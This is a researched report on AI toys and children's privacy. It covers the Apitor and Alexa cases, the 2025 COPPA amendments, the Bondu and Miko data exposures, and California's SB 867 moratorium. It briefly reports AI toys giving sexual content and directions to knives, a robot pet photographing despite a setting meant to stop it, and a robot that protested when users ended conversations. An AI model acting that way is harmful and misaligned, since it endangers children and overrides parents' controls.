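Children in the Apitor case revealed their location without having to say anything, so teaching them to be careful about what they say would have made no difference. Removing JPush would have stopped the collection without affecting how the robots moved. A talking toy has to receive what a child says, but its maker can choose where to process the words and whether to keep them.

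Parental consent also works better for location than for recorded conversations. If Apitor had asked parents whether an analytics company could know where their child was, they could have given a sensible answer, because they knew where the child lived and went to school. A parent who lets a toy record conversations has to agree before knowing what the child will say.

Apitor was not unusual in adding other companies' software to a children's app. In June 2026 the security news site Cybernews examined ten Android apps for robot and AI toys, including Miko, Loona and Sphero. TechRadar's *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* reports the results.

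| What the researchers found | Apps, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Requested precise location | 10 |
| Requested Bluetooth scanning | 8 |
| Contained at least one outside tracker | 7 |
| Requested the microphone | 6 |
| Requested the camera | 5 |
| Contained advertising and profiling trackers | 2 |
| Contained a location tracker | 1 (Loona) |

These numbers are less alarming than they look. Android classes half of the permissions the apps requested as "dangerous", its term for any permission that could expose private data, and a talking robot needs a microphone. Most of the trackers reported crashes or measured how people used the app. TechRadar goes too far when it concludes that the toys have been building behavioural profiles of children, because finding a tracker in an app does not show what it sent. But Apitor's app also had a plausible reason to request location, and parents could not have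 noticed that another company was using the same permission.

### The 2025 amendments

The FTC began reviewing its COPPA rules in July 2019, partly because of voice-enabled devices, and received more than 175,000 comments. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) took effect on 23 June 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes, several of which affect talking toys.

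| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric data | Not listed as personal information | Listed, including voiceprints and facial templates |
| Disclosure to third parties | Parents could refuse it and still agree to collection | The company must also get separate consent, unless the disclosure is integral to the service |
| Retention | No longer than reasonably necessary | The same limit, an explicit ban on indefinite retention, and a published written policy |
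| Security | Reasonable procedures | A written programme with risk assessments at least once a year |

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that lets software recognise a speaker. The rules already covered recordings, so the change matters most when a company deletes the audio and keeps the voiceprint. The mothers who sued over Hello Barbie proposed a doll that would recognise its owner's voice to avoid recording guests. The maker of such a doll would now need consent for the voiceprint, and the doll would still have to pick up a guest's voice before it could distinguish the guest from the owner.

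The requirement for separate consent covers some uses of children's data to train AI. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) highlights this part of the FTC's commentary, and Morrison Foerster explains that the FTC does not consider disclosure for AI training integral to a service. A toymaker that gave transcripts to another company for AI training would therefore have to ask parents separately. Sending a child's words to an outside model to get a reply is probably integral to the service.

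But the requirement concerns disclosure to third parties, and a company that trains its own software on children's speech, as Amazon did, discloses nothing by doing so. The company would still need the parent's general consent and would have to justify how long it keeps the data, but a parent might not be able to refuse the training and still use the toy.

The retention policy must state why the company collects the data, why it needs to keep it and when it will delete it. Amazon's old default would now clearly break the rules. Curio at least sets a limit of 90 days. The FTC did not set a maximum, so a company could choose several years and wait for someone to challenge it. Publishing the policy should make a challenge easier, because campaigners and rival companies can read it even if most parents don't.

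### Companion chatbots and AI toys

On 11 September 2025, nine days after the government filed the Apitor case, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' attention and how they use or share personal information from conversations.

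These questions address oversharing more directly than either case did. A company that earns more when people talk longer has a reason to build a chatbot that encourages them to say more, and the FTC can compel it to hand over documents that outside researchers never see. The inquiry is a study, and the FTC has not accused anyone in it of breaking the law, although it can use what it learns to open investigations. Such studies can take years. The FTC began studying social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

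None of the seven companies is a toymaker. As of December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought a case against the maker of a toy that converses using generative AI. Children could program Apitor's robots, but the robots did not hold conversations. Congress has shown more interest in AI toys, and Axios' *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says* (2025) reports that two senators wrote to six companies about them.

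The FTC may be investigating AI toys privately, but it has limited resources. In a review of the agency's 2025 work, Perkins Coie noted that it had two commissioners instead of the usual five. Cases against larger services can also bring bigger penalties. In 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle claims that it had illegally collected children's data, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. That is 16 times what Amazon paid over Alexa.

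### The limits of a parent's consent

Under COPPA, companies must get a parent's consent before they collect a child's data. This works reasonably well for a form with boxes for a name and a birthday. A toymaker can truthfully tell parents that it will collect "conversations", but the parents cannot know whether those will be about dinosaurs or about a father who has lost his job. The toy also influences what the child says, for example by asking about family. Parents would have to know both what the toy will ask and what their child might answer, and a toy that uses generative AI has no script for them to read.

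In a poll by Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, 83% of parents were at least moderately concerned about AI toys collecting personal information. But all the parents in the Hello Barbie study clicked the consent button without comment. A notice that describes the data only in general terms gives parents little to think about, so they may not have been careless.

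The rule against asking for more information than an activity needs could help, because it limits the company even when a parent has consented. A game may require a child's name, but it does not require details of who the child's parents argue with. But when the activity is conversation, almost any question can seem necessary. The FTC did not use this rule against Apitor, even though children could not connect their robots without granting location access.

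The right to review and delete lets parents reconsider once they know what the child has said. To use it, they have to read or listen to the conversations, and they can delete only what they think to look for. The Alexa case also showed that parents cannot tell whether a deletion has worked.

Consent from one parent also leaves out the other people a child talks about. The rules' definition of personal information explicitly includes facts about the child's parents but does not mention siblings or friends. COPPA also stops protecting children when they turn 13, so two classmates with the same Apitor robot could have different rights. The hardest case is a child who tells a toy that a parent is hurting them, because parents' right to review their child's data has no exception for a parent the child fears.

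Abolishing consent would not solve these problems. Some parents would refuse any recording, and they should be able to. But limits on how long a company keeps a child's conversations and how it uses them protect the child even when the parent guessed wrong about what the child would say. If Amazon had deleted each request after answering it, parents would not have needed to delete the requests themselves.

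## Bondu and Miko: exposed conversations from AI toys in 2026

Makers of generative AI toys have a new reason to store what children say, because a toy can bring up last week's conversation only if someone has kept a record of it. In January 2026, two security researchers discovered that anyone with a Google account could read more than 50,000 conversations between children and Bondu, an AI toy for ages three to nine. In February, two US senators reported that Miko, another AI toy maker, had left thousands of its robot's spoken replies online, where anyone could download them.

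### Bondu's open console

Joseph Thacker has spent years finding security flaws for rewards. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) recounts that a neighbour who had ordered two Bondu toys for her children asked him whether they were safe. He brought in a friend, Joel Margolis, who searched for about half an hour before noticing the address of a "console" in the technical information that Bondu's website sends to browsers. The page's only button was "Login with Google". Margolis signed in with his own account, expecting a page for parents, and reached the control panel that Bondu's staff used. Thacker got in with his own account too.

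A Google login identifies a visitor's account but doesn't show whether that person works for Bondu. The console should also have checked the account against a list of staff, but it evidently let in anyone who signed in.

Each child's record contained their name and birth date, the names of family members, their likes and dislikes, and the name they had given the toy. It also listed goals the parent had set for the child. Thacker gives no examples of these goals, but a parent who wanted help with bed-wetting or shyness could have told the company something the child would hate a stranger to know. The child's past conversations were available with the profile. The console also showed each toy's rough location, based on its internet address, along with its battery level and whether it was awake.

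WIRED reported the discovery on 29 January in *An AI Toy Exposed 50,000 Logs of its Chats with Kids...* It is unclear how many children had these 50,000 conversations.

Thacker and Margolis also found that anyone who guessed a child's ID number could retrieve that child's profile from the system that supplied data to Bondu's app. From the console, they could also have restarted toys and changed their built-in software, but they could not have listened through a microphone or altered what a toy said mid-conversation. Bondu automatically deleted sound recordings after a set period, so a visitor to the console could read what a child had said months earlier but probably not hear it.

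### Ten minutes to close it

Margolis emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 pm on Saturday 10 January, and an hour later he contacted the chief executive, Fateen Anam Rafid, on LinkedIn. He sent the full report at 6:44. By 6:54 the company had taken the console offline, and by the next day it had fixed both flaws. It also found a few more flaws in its own checks. The makers of CloudPets, by comparison, never answered the people who warned them.

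According to Thacker, Bondu's access logs showed that nobody except the two researchers had got into the console without permission. This is fairly good evidence, since every visitor had to sign in with a Google account and should have left a trace. The logs are weaker evidence about the other flaw, because somebody guessing ID numbers might never have used the console. Thacker also doesn't say how long the console had been open or how far back the logs went.

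In a letter to Bondu on 3 February, Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, quoted the company's website as saying that access to personal data was "strictly limited to authorized core team members who need it" (Hassan, 2026). Thacker had learned that the whole team shared customer support, so everyone had access. Both statements could be true if Bondu had authorized the whole team, so the promise offered very little protection. Thacker points out that criminals often trick or bribe support staff, and at Bondu they could have targeted any employee.

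As far as Thacker could tell, Bondu's privacy policy disclosed its data collection. A parent who read the policy carefully could have known that the company would keep the conversations, but not that it had left them exposed.

### Miko's half of the conversation

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal first wrote to toymakers in December 2025. After Miko replied, their staff recorded the traffic between a Miko robot and the company's servers. In a letter of 11 February, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026), the senators reported finding Miko's replies from thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of conversations with children, going back to December. Senator Blumenthal's office added that the replies often included names and that Miko took them down after receiving the letter.

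The senators did not explain why the files existed. The most likely reason is that a server turned each reply into an audio file for the robot to download, and that Miko neither protected the files nor deleted them afterwards.

Miko denied that there had been a breach and said that it stored no children's voices. The senators' findings don't contradict the statement about voices, because they found the robot's replies. But a reply can reveal much of what the child said. Suppose a stranger had downloaded the following invented replies to a child called Maya.

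| Invented reply from the toy | What the stranger could work out |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry your grandpa is in hospital, Maya. Shall we make him a card?" | The child's first name, and that her grandfather is ill |
| "Two houses means two bedrooms! Where will you sleep this weekend?" | Her parents probably live apart |
| "It's OK to feel scared when grown-ups shout. Did it happen again last night?" | Adults around her quarrel, and she has mentioned it before |
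| "Wow! Tell me more." | Almost nothing |

A good listener shows attention by repeating part of what the other person said, so the more attentive a toy seems, the more its replies reveal about what the child said. An eavesdropper would have learned much less from Hello Barbie's stock remarks. Replies also reveal less when the toy mishears. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo replied about being "a happy little bot", and somebody who had only that reply would hardly have guessed what the child had said.

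Replies alone are therefore an incomplete record, and nobody could use them to imitate a child's voice. They would also be hard to connect to a particular family if they contained only a first name. The senators did not say whether the files included a device number or anything else that would let a stranger group all the replies to one child, which would have made them far more revealing. Still, Miko's statement about voices doesn't address the main concern, whether strangers could learn what children had told the robot.

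### What Miko keeps

Miko last updated its *Privacy policy* (2026) on 30 March, seven weeks after the letter and shortly before companies had to publish their retention policies under COPPA. Miko says it deletes a child's audio once software has turned it into text. It keeps transcripts of the child's words and the robot's answers until the account is deleted.

Miko says it saves these transcripts "without Personal Data", which seems to conflict with the rest of its policy. If Miko deletes a family's transcripts along with the family's account, it must be able to tell whose they are. It also says it keeps transcripts partly to give parents progress reports. COPPA would probably still treat such transcripts as personal information. Removing names would not be enough to protect privacy anyway, since "my dad lost his job" is private even without a name.

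Miko's policy is also unclear about how long the company keeps transcripts after a family stops using the robot. An account becomes inactive after 24 months without use. Under one part of the policy, Miko deletes the data 24 months later, four years after the last use, but another part suggests that it does so as soon as the account becomes inactive. Parents can ask for earlier deletion, which Miko promises to complete within 45 days, although copies may stay in backups for around another 90 days.

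The senators had also asked why Miko might keep biometric data for three years after a family last used the product, and what it meant by collecting "emotional states". The policy still includes both provisions, without an explanation. Miko also says that training the robot to recognise a face happens entirely on the device and that the data never leaves it, so it's unclear what biometric data the three-year limit covers.

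### Exposed data and misused data

A stranger could have read either company's records. Whether anyone did, and whether anyone used the records to hurt a child, are separate questions.

| | Bondu | Miko |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could reach | Full transcripts and children's profiles | The robot's spoken replies |
| Who is known to have reached it | Thacker and Margolis | Senate staff |
| Evidence about anyone else | The company's check of its console logs found nobody | No check of logs appears to be public |
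| Known misuse | None | None |

Miko may be right to deny a breach if the word means that somebody forced their way in, and by that definition Bondu did not have one either. The distinction is unlikely to comfort parents, because a thief can take data from an unsecured database without breaking in, and the owner may find it harder to notice the intrusion.

Hassan raised two possible harms from the Bondu records. The first is that identity thieves can use children's details to open accounts or take out loans. The victims may not find out until they are adults, so the absence of reports by December 2026 is weak evidence that no thief has the data. But Thacker does not list Social Security numbers among the records, so a thief would have needed more than Bondu held. The second, more immediate danger is that the information "lets someone lure a child into a really dangerous situation", as one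 of the researchers warned in WIRED. A stranger who knew about a four-year-old's brother, favourite animal and private name for a toy would sound familiar to the child.

### What language models changed

Hello Barbie's writers decided in advance which answers the doll should remember, such as one about a grandmother's death. A toy built on a language model can talk about almost anything, so nobody can predict what will matter later, and it is simpler to keep everything.

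The model also has no memory between requests, so the toymaker's software has to send it the relevant history each time to make it seem to remember a child. Thacker and Margolis found that Bondu's servers built a prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, from the child's profile and previous conversations. That is why Bondu kept the conversations. A summary serves the same purpose and is cheaper to send, but it is another copy of what the child said, and a thief could read it more quickly.

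This arrangement can send old disclosures out again. A girl who mentions on Monday that her father has lost his job may ask on Friday how many teeth a shark has. If the software includes Monday's conversation for context, it sends the news about her father along with the question about sharks, even though it is irrelevant to the answer. Thacker does not say how much history Bondu sent each time, so this may happen less often than the design allows.

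The text also goes to the company that supplies the AI model. Bondu used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, and The Verge reported in December 2025 that at least four of five AI toys tested by researchers seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's models. Closing the console did not delete any copies those companies held. There is no evidence that they mishandled any, but a parent now has to trust the model provider's security as well as the toymaker's. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) noted that OpenAI itself says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13.

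A language model also lets a toy ask follow-up questions about whatever a child brings up. Miko (2026) advertises "open-ended voice interaction" as a benefit for young children, and it may well be more fun than a script. But Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal warned in their December letter that children in "free-flowing conversations" would "share troves of personal information" (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). They offered no evidence, and none of the experiments with children compared a scripted toy with one that can improvise. Their prediction is plausible, though, because the adults in Zhan's trial answered most of the personal questions chatbots asked them.

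### The letters to toymakers

In their December letter, the senators asked Mattel, Little Learners Toys, Miko, Curio, FoloToy and Keyi Robot to answer eight questions by 6 January 2026. Several were about privacy. The senators asked what data the toys collected, whether the makers shared it with AI companies or anyone else, and whether parents could switch off all data collection and online AI functions.

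The day after the deadline, 67 organisations and 42 individuals asked the six companies to publish their answers, as Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026) reports. None of the full answers appears to be public. What is known of them comes from the letters the senators sent back to three of the companies on 11 February.

| Company | Part of its answer | What the senators asked next |
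|---|---|---|
| Miko | It practised data minimisation and had kidSAFE certification | Why it had left the replies open, which AI models it used, and what kidSAFE had tested |
| Curio | kidSAFE had audited one of its toys in 2024 | Whether voice recordings left the toy, and why two AI companies had vanished from its privacy policy |
| FoloToy | It limited the range and style of its toys' responses for children and worked with the German testing company TÜV Rheinland | Whether it kept transcripts, recorded when nobody was pressing the button, or had given data to the Chinese government |

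The two AI companies removed from the list in Curio's policy were OpenAI and Perplexity AI, according to the letter to Curio from the Office of Senator Blackburn. Curio may have stopped using them, or it may never have used them and was correcting a mistake, which would fit OpenAI's statement that Curio was not a customer. It may also have taken them off the list even though they still received the text. A parent could not tell which from the policy, and the difference matters to anyone whose child had been talking to the toy for a year.

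The senators asked FoloToy about the Chinese government in the letter from Senator Blackburn's office, but they presented no evidence that the company, which gives an address in Singapore, had shared anything.

Miko and Curio had both cited kidSAFE, the programme that certified Hello Barbie a decade earlier. Thacker noticed that Bondu's website also displayed two certifications, which he doesn't name. These seals may show that somebody reviewed a company's consent forms and policies, but evidently not that anyone checked whether a stranger could open its database.

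Hassan's ten questions to Bondu covered more of the company's internal practices. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) highlights those on whether Bondu monitored chats and limited its employees' access. Hassan also asked whether adults could have records from their childhood deleted, and whether children have any protection when they play with somebody else's toy, the problem that led to the Hello Barbie lawsuit.

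Hassan's hardest questions were about abuse. She asked whether Bondu watched for signs that somebody was hurting a child, how many cases it had reported to the police, and whether it checked that deleting data at a parent's request would not destroy evidence of a crime. A company that did all this might protect a child nobody else was listening to, but it would also have to search every child's conversations and keep some that a parent wanted deleted. That is the opposite of what she demanded in most of the letter, and she did not say how Bondu should choose. She asked for a reply by 23 February, and none appears to be public.

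### Regulators and retailers

Members of Congress cannot fine a toymaker, so some of them turned to federal agencies. Senators asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to explain by 31 January how it would protect children from AI toys, including toys that can collect sensitive information "even when they appear to be turned off", according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Playtime with AI* (2026). On 12 March another group urged the FTC to investigate whether makers of AI toys were misleading the public or failing to protect children's privacy. In their letter, they also supported the FTC's existing study of companion chatbots (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026).

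Blumenthal's office calls the senators' questioning of Miko an investigation. No lawsuit or enforcement action against Miko or Bondu seems to have become public by early December 2026. Parents who sue might face the same obstacle as the families in the VTech case, since nobody can identify a child whom the exposure harmed.

Shops have had a more visible effect. On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon removed toys from Miko, Curio and at least six other brands, though Fairplay said it had missed a few. Bondu is not among the brands Fairplay listed. Amazon, which had paid $25 million over its own recordings of children, now requires AI toy makers to get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements.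 eBay had not followed by 3 December.

Miko's robot had improved by the time of the ban. In their 2026 tests, PIRG's researchers found the Miko 3 less likely to protest when they ended a conversation, and parents could now turn off its chatbot entirely. Miko quoted PIRG as finding that it had the most consistent safety guardrails. But guardrails mostly control what a toy says to a child, so its maker can still store every word of the conversation. Parents can't always rely on the settings either. Another toy in the same tests took photographs even though the researchers had switched on a setting to prevent it.

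Amazon has not explained how its approval process will work, including whether toymakers will have to name the outside companies that receive a child's words or limit how long they keep transcripts. Laws in California and New York will soon stop the sale of many of these toys for several years, whatever Amazon decides.

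## California's four-year pause on toys with companion chatbots

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867, which stops anyone in California from making or selling toys with companion chatbots until 2031. Its author, Democratic state senator Steve Padilla, calls it the first such pause in the country. The state Senate passed it 39–0 and the Assembly 74–1. The law should keep many children's conversations off company servers, but lawmakers passed it mainly for other reasons, and it does not mention data.

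### What the law forbids

Under the final text of SB 867, nobody may manufacture, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possess one with intent to sell it, or offer one to a retailer. The law defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Families may keep toys they already own, whereas Germany's ban on Cayla covered possession. But SB 867 applies to any "person", so a Californian parent who resold a used AI toy online would probably break it.

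The text of the ban gives no start date. California laws passed without an urgency clause normally take effect on the following 1 January, and *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), from the trade blog toynews-online.biz, gives the date as 1 January 2027. Shops could therefore sell the toys for Christmas 2026 but could not sell leftover stock in January. The ban expires automatically on 1 January 2031.

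Padilla's draft (California Legislature, 2025) covered toys for children aged 12 or younger. Amendments in February 2026 raised the age limit to under 18, and amendments in late August lowered it to under 16.

Another August amendment may matter more in practice because it extended the law to products marketed to children. Earlier versions covered only products that the manufacturer had designed or intended for them. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that many Amazon listings promoted AI toys for children as young as three while giving an age range of 16 to 18. Under the final law, listing an older age range would not exempt a toy marketed to young children.

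SB 867 extends SB 243, a 2025 California law on companion chatbots, and uses the same remedies. A person who "suffers injury in fact" can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. That minimum would help people whose loss is hard to price, but they must still show an injury, which the families who sued VTech could not do. A parent who had paid for an illegal toy might count the price as an injury. Parents whose only complaint was that a company had kept their child's words would have a weaker case, because the law does not forbid keeping them.

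The state's Department of Justice also expects to investigate and prosecute violations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that this would cost up to $850,000 a year and require a lawyer, an investigator, a technology specialist and a secretary. The work depends on funding from the legislature.

### Which toys count

The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people use through ordinary language and that gives "adaptive, human-like responses". It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Nothing in the definition concerns recordings, transcripts or servers.

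| Product | Does the ban cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI plush toy that remembers earlier conversations | Almost certainly | It talks like a friend and can continue a relationship from one day to the next |
| The same toy without memory | Unclear | It may meet a child's social needs, but it starts afresh each time |
| Smart speaker that keeps no relationship | No | The law excludes it, provided its replies are also unlikely to provoke emotional responses |
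| Doll that plays fixed lines | Probably not | Its replies do not adapt to the child |

Whether the ban covers a toy without memory depends partly on the word "including". If human-like features and a lasting relationship are only examples of how a chatbot meets social needs, the toy could still qualify. If they are requirements, a manufacturer might be able to avoid the ban by removing the toy's memory. Even then, "multiple interactions" could mean several exchanges in one afternoon. A three-year-old may also feel that a toy bear is the same friend every morning, even if it stores nothing from the day before.

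Removing a toy's memory would not necessarily protect privacy, because a company could stop giving the language model old conversations and still store every transcript on its servers. But a toy that stored its memory of a child only on an internal chip, and sent no data to anyone, would almost certainly be illegal.

The exclusion for speakers has a similar weakness. Amazon paid $25 million over Alexa, partly because it had kept children's recordings indefinitely, yet the Alexa speakers of that period would probably have qualified for it. Newer assistants that chat freely and remember their users may not qualify.

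It is also unclear whether a fixed script exempts a toy from the ban. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) contrasts Hello Barbie with today's AI toys but does not say whether the ban would cover Hello Barbie. A doll that plays a random line when squeezed should be legal. But Hello Barbie selected its lines based on what the child said, and it could store details such as a grandmother's death for weeks. A court could reasonably call it a companion chatbot even though people wrote every line.

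### What the toy tests found

The main evidence before lawmakers was the 2025 toy testing by Murray and colleagues at U.S. PIRG Education Fund. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes a letter from CALPIRG, the group's Californian partner. CALPIRG warned that the toys had few or no parental controls and could record a child's voice and collect other sensitive data, such as by scanning faces. Most of the letter was about unsafe content and children's social development.

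In further work that December, PIRG noted Miko's warning that it "may share some data with third-party game developers and advertising partners" (The National, 2025). PIRG urged regulators to enforce the consumer protection and privacy laws that already apply to AI products. This would not itself require a ban, though CALPIRG supported one.

PIRG published its next tests in November 2026, two months after Newsom signed the law. Daily Voice reports that the researchers tested seven toys and found that two of them, Curio's Grok rocket and Ropet's robotic pet Kamomo, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, as the Grok rocket had before. Kamomo also photographed a researcher despite "Minor Mode", a setting meant to prevent it from doing so.

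The photographs are perhaps the most worrying privacy finding, because a parent who found and turned on the right setting would still not have protected the child. SB 867 addresses this problem only in toys that contain a companion chatbot, so a silent robotic pet that took the same photographs would remain legal to sell.

The tests drew more attention for unsafe content than for privacy, because two of the seven toys gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects such as knives. The researchers were adults who deliberately pushed the toys into these conversations, so the tests do not show how often a child would hear such answers. This limitation matters less for the privacy findings, because an always-on microphone will pick up a child's voice as readily as a researcher's.

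Child safety groups also found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Some sellers promised that a toy could imitate a relative's voice or track a child's emotional development. Parents who buy these toys are partly paying for data collection, because copying a voice requires a recording of it and tracking a child's emotions probably requires months of records.

Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It found extensive data collection, features that encourage emotional attachment, and unreliable performance. It advises against AI toys for children aged 5 and under but recommends only caution for ages 6 to 12, which is less strict than California's ban. It also says nobody under 18 should use AI companions, and that AI toys share key features with them.

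The same organisation surveyed 1,004 parents of children aged up to eight in December 2025. According to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) reports that more than 80% were concerned about data collection, so at least 29% had bought or were considering an AI toy despite that concern. Most parents did not want the toy to be their child's friend, but nearly one in five did.

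### The case for a pause

Padilla argued that safety rules for AI toys were "in their infancy" and needed time to catch up. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said companion chatbots use "engagement, memory, and persuasion to build relationships" with children who are still learning to tell human relationships from artificial ones. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics warned that children could become emotionally dependent on the toys.

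Privacy played a small part in this case. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, lists data privacy last of four risks, after sexual content, dangerous objects and addictive features. Neither committee's analysis mentions the Bondu and Miko exposures, although both had become public months before the Assembly hearing. The Assembly committee wrote that Hello Barbie, which it believed Mattel had withdrawn over privacy, "in no way rivals the potential dangers" of today's toys.

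In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, which would have kept from children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using such products, and argued that adolescents must learn to use AI safely. SB 867 is easier to reconcile with that view, because a 15-year-old can still use a chatbot on a phone. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed SB 867 as part of a package that also limits chatbot sessions.

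The pause can protect privacy only to a limited extent, because a child who cannot have a talking bear may confide in a parent's phone or a smart speaker instead. Another company will then receive what the child says.

### The case for regulating the toys instead

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in March 2026, when the bill still covered toys for everyone under 18. Its *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the bill would treat a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as one with no safeguards, leaving manufacturers no reason to compete on safety. This slightly overstates the problem, since manufacturers can still sell in most other places and may want a product ready for 2031. But the objection applies strongly to privacy, because a manufacturer cannot make a companion toy legal in California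 by collecting less data.

Reason also warned that the ban could cover tutoring tools and learning platforms. Lawmakers later limited it to physical products, which should exclude software sold on its own. The paediatricians had assured lawmakers that the bill "does not prohibit educational technologies", but the final text has no exemption for education, so a toy bear that taught Spanish through friendly conversation would probably be illegal. Even the US senators who criticised AI toys in December 2025 wrote that AI could help children with "learning and accessibility", according to the Office of Senator Blackburn.

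Reason's best point is that the ban postpones the problem without solving it. SB 867 does not require any agency to write standards, fund research or report back. If the legislature does nothing more, companies can start selling toys with companion chatbots again in 2031 without meeting any new toy standard. The pause is valuable mainly if lawmakers use the four years to develop better rules.

The California Retailers Association had a narrower complaint. It wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final law does not include that condition. The request is reasonable for a small shop, which cannot tell from a box whether a toy can sustain a relationship. It is less persuasive from a company such as Amazon, which has begun to screen AI toys itself. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares the new checks to those Amazon might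 usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets.

The Civil Justice Association of California, a business group, warned that unclear definitions would lead to lawsuits. It objected mainly to the definition of "toy", which lawmakers have since narrowed. But the example of the toy without memory suggests that the definition of "companion chatbot" could cause as much trouble.

Padilla had also proposed a bill to regulate chatbots more generally. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes requirements for chatbot operators, including annual independent audits, and provisions that would let prosecutors and harmed children sue. The bill also restricted advertising aimed at children. The audits could cover what a company stores, which a ban on selling toys does not address.

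Neither side's argument depends much on privacy. Supporters could argue from unsafe content and emotional attachment alone, and Reason does not discuss privacy. Privacy alone is a better argument for regulation than for a ban, because lawmakers already know how to limit what data a company collects and how long the company keeps it. The best reason for a pause is that nobody knows how much attachment to a talking toy is bad for a four-year-old, which makes it harder to write a standard for attachment.

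A ban is easier to check than a limit on the data companies keep, which is a practical advantage for privacy. An investigator can buy a toy and find out within minutes whether it talks like a companion, but cannot see what the company keeps on its servers. COPPA already limited how long companies could keep children's data, but Amazon still kept recordings for years.

### Laws elsewhere

The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) reported on 1 June that matching New York bills on chatbots in toys, AB 11144 and SB 9408, were awaiting votes in the state's two chambers. By then, at least ten other states, including Colorado, Washington and Georgia, had passed broader laws in 2026 on companion chatbots or similar AI. On 3 December, campaigners were urging more states to ban AI toys for children, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and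 Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

The European Union's new toy rules allow AI toys to be sold under certain conditions. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. The government was investigating one of them, a plush bunny marketed for toddlers, because it had given sexualised answers.

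## Designing a talking toy that collects less

Toys with companion chatbots can return to California's shops in 2031, but no agency has to write a privacy standard for them before then. Designers have little other guidance. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) notes that there is little practical advice on privacy techniques meant specifically for children. But most parts of a more private toy already exist in products or prototypes. Suppose a company wants to combine them in a plush fox that tells stories, answers questions and chats with children aged four to eight.

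### When the microphone is on

The safest choice is a button in the fox's paw, like Kumma's, wired so that the microphone has power only while a child is pressing the button. When nobody is pressing it, a software fault couldn't make the fox record two parents talking across the room. But the child has to keep pressing while speaking, and will sometimes let go before the end of a sentence. The fox could still record a friend who speaks while someone is pressing the button.

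A wake word such as "Hey Fox" would leave both hands free. A small program inside the toy compares every sound with the phrase and discards whatever doesn't match. Sensory's *AI That Listens, Sees, and Understands* advertises wake words for children's products that can run on the device. But the microphone has to stay on, and when the program mistakes another sound for the phrase, the toy can record words that weren't meant for it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that AI toys responded to non-speech noises and conversations meant for somebody else, and sometimes failed to respond when testers spoke to them.

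The fox should therefore have a button. The toy should also work without a phone app, or with one that contains no software from other companies, because the trackers TechRadar described can collect data even when the microphone is off.

### Recognising speech inside the toy

If the fox turns speech into text itself, the child's voice never has to leave the house. In *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children*, Dutta, Chandupatla and Hansen (2025) tested whether this could work on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. They further trained several sizes of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser on conversations between children aged 8 to 11 and a virtual science tutor. The error rate in the table counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words the children said. The times are calculated from the speeds the team measured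 on a nine-second recording.

| Model after extra training | Error rate | Time to transcribe nine seconds of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, compressed | 19.3% | 2.8 seconds |
| Tiny | 15.9% | 3.5 seconds |
| Base | 13.9% | 5.5 seconds |
| Small | 13.0% | 17 seconds |

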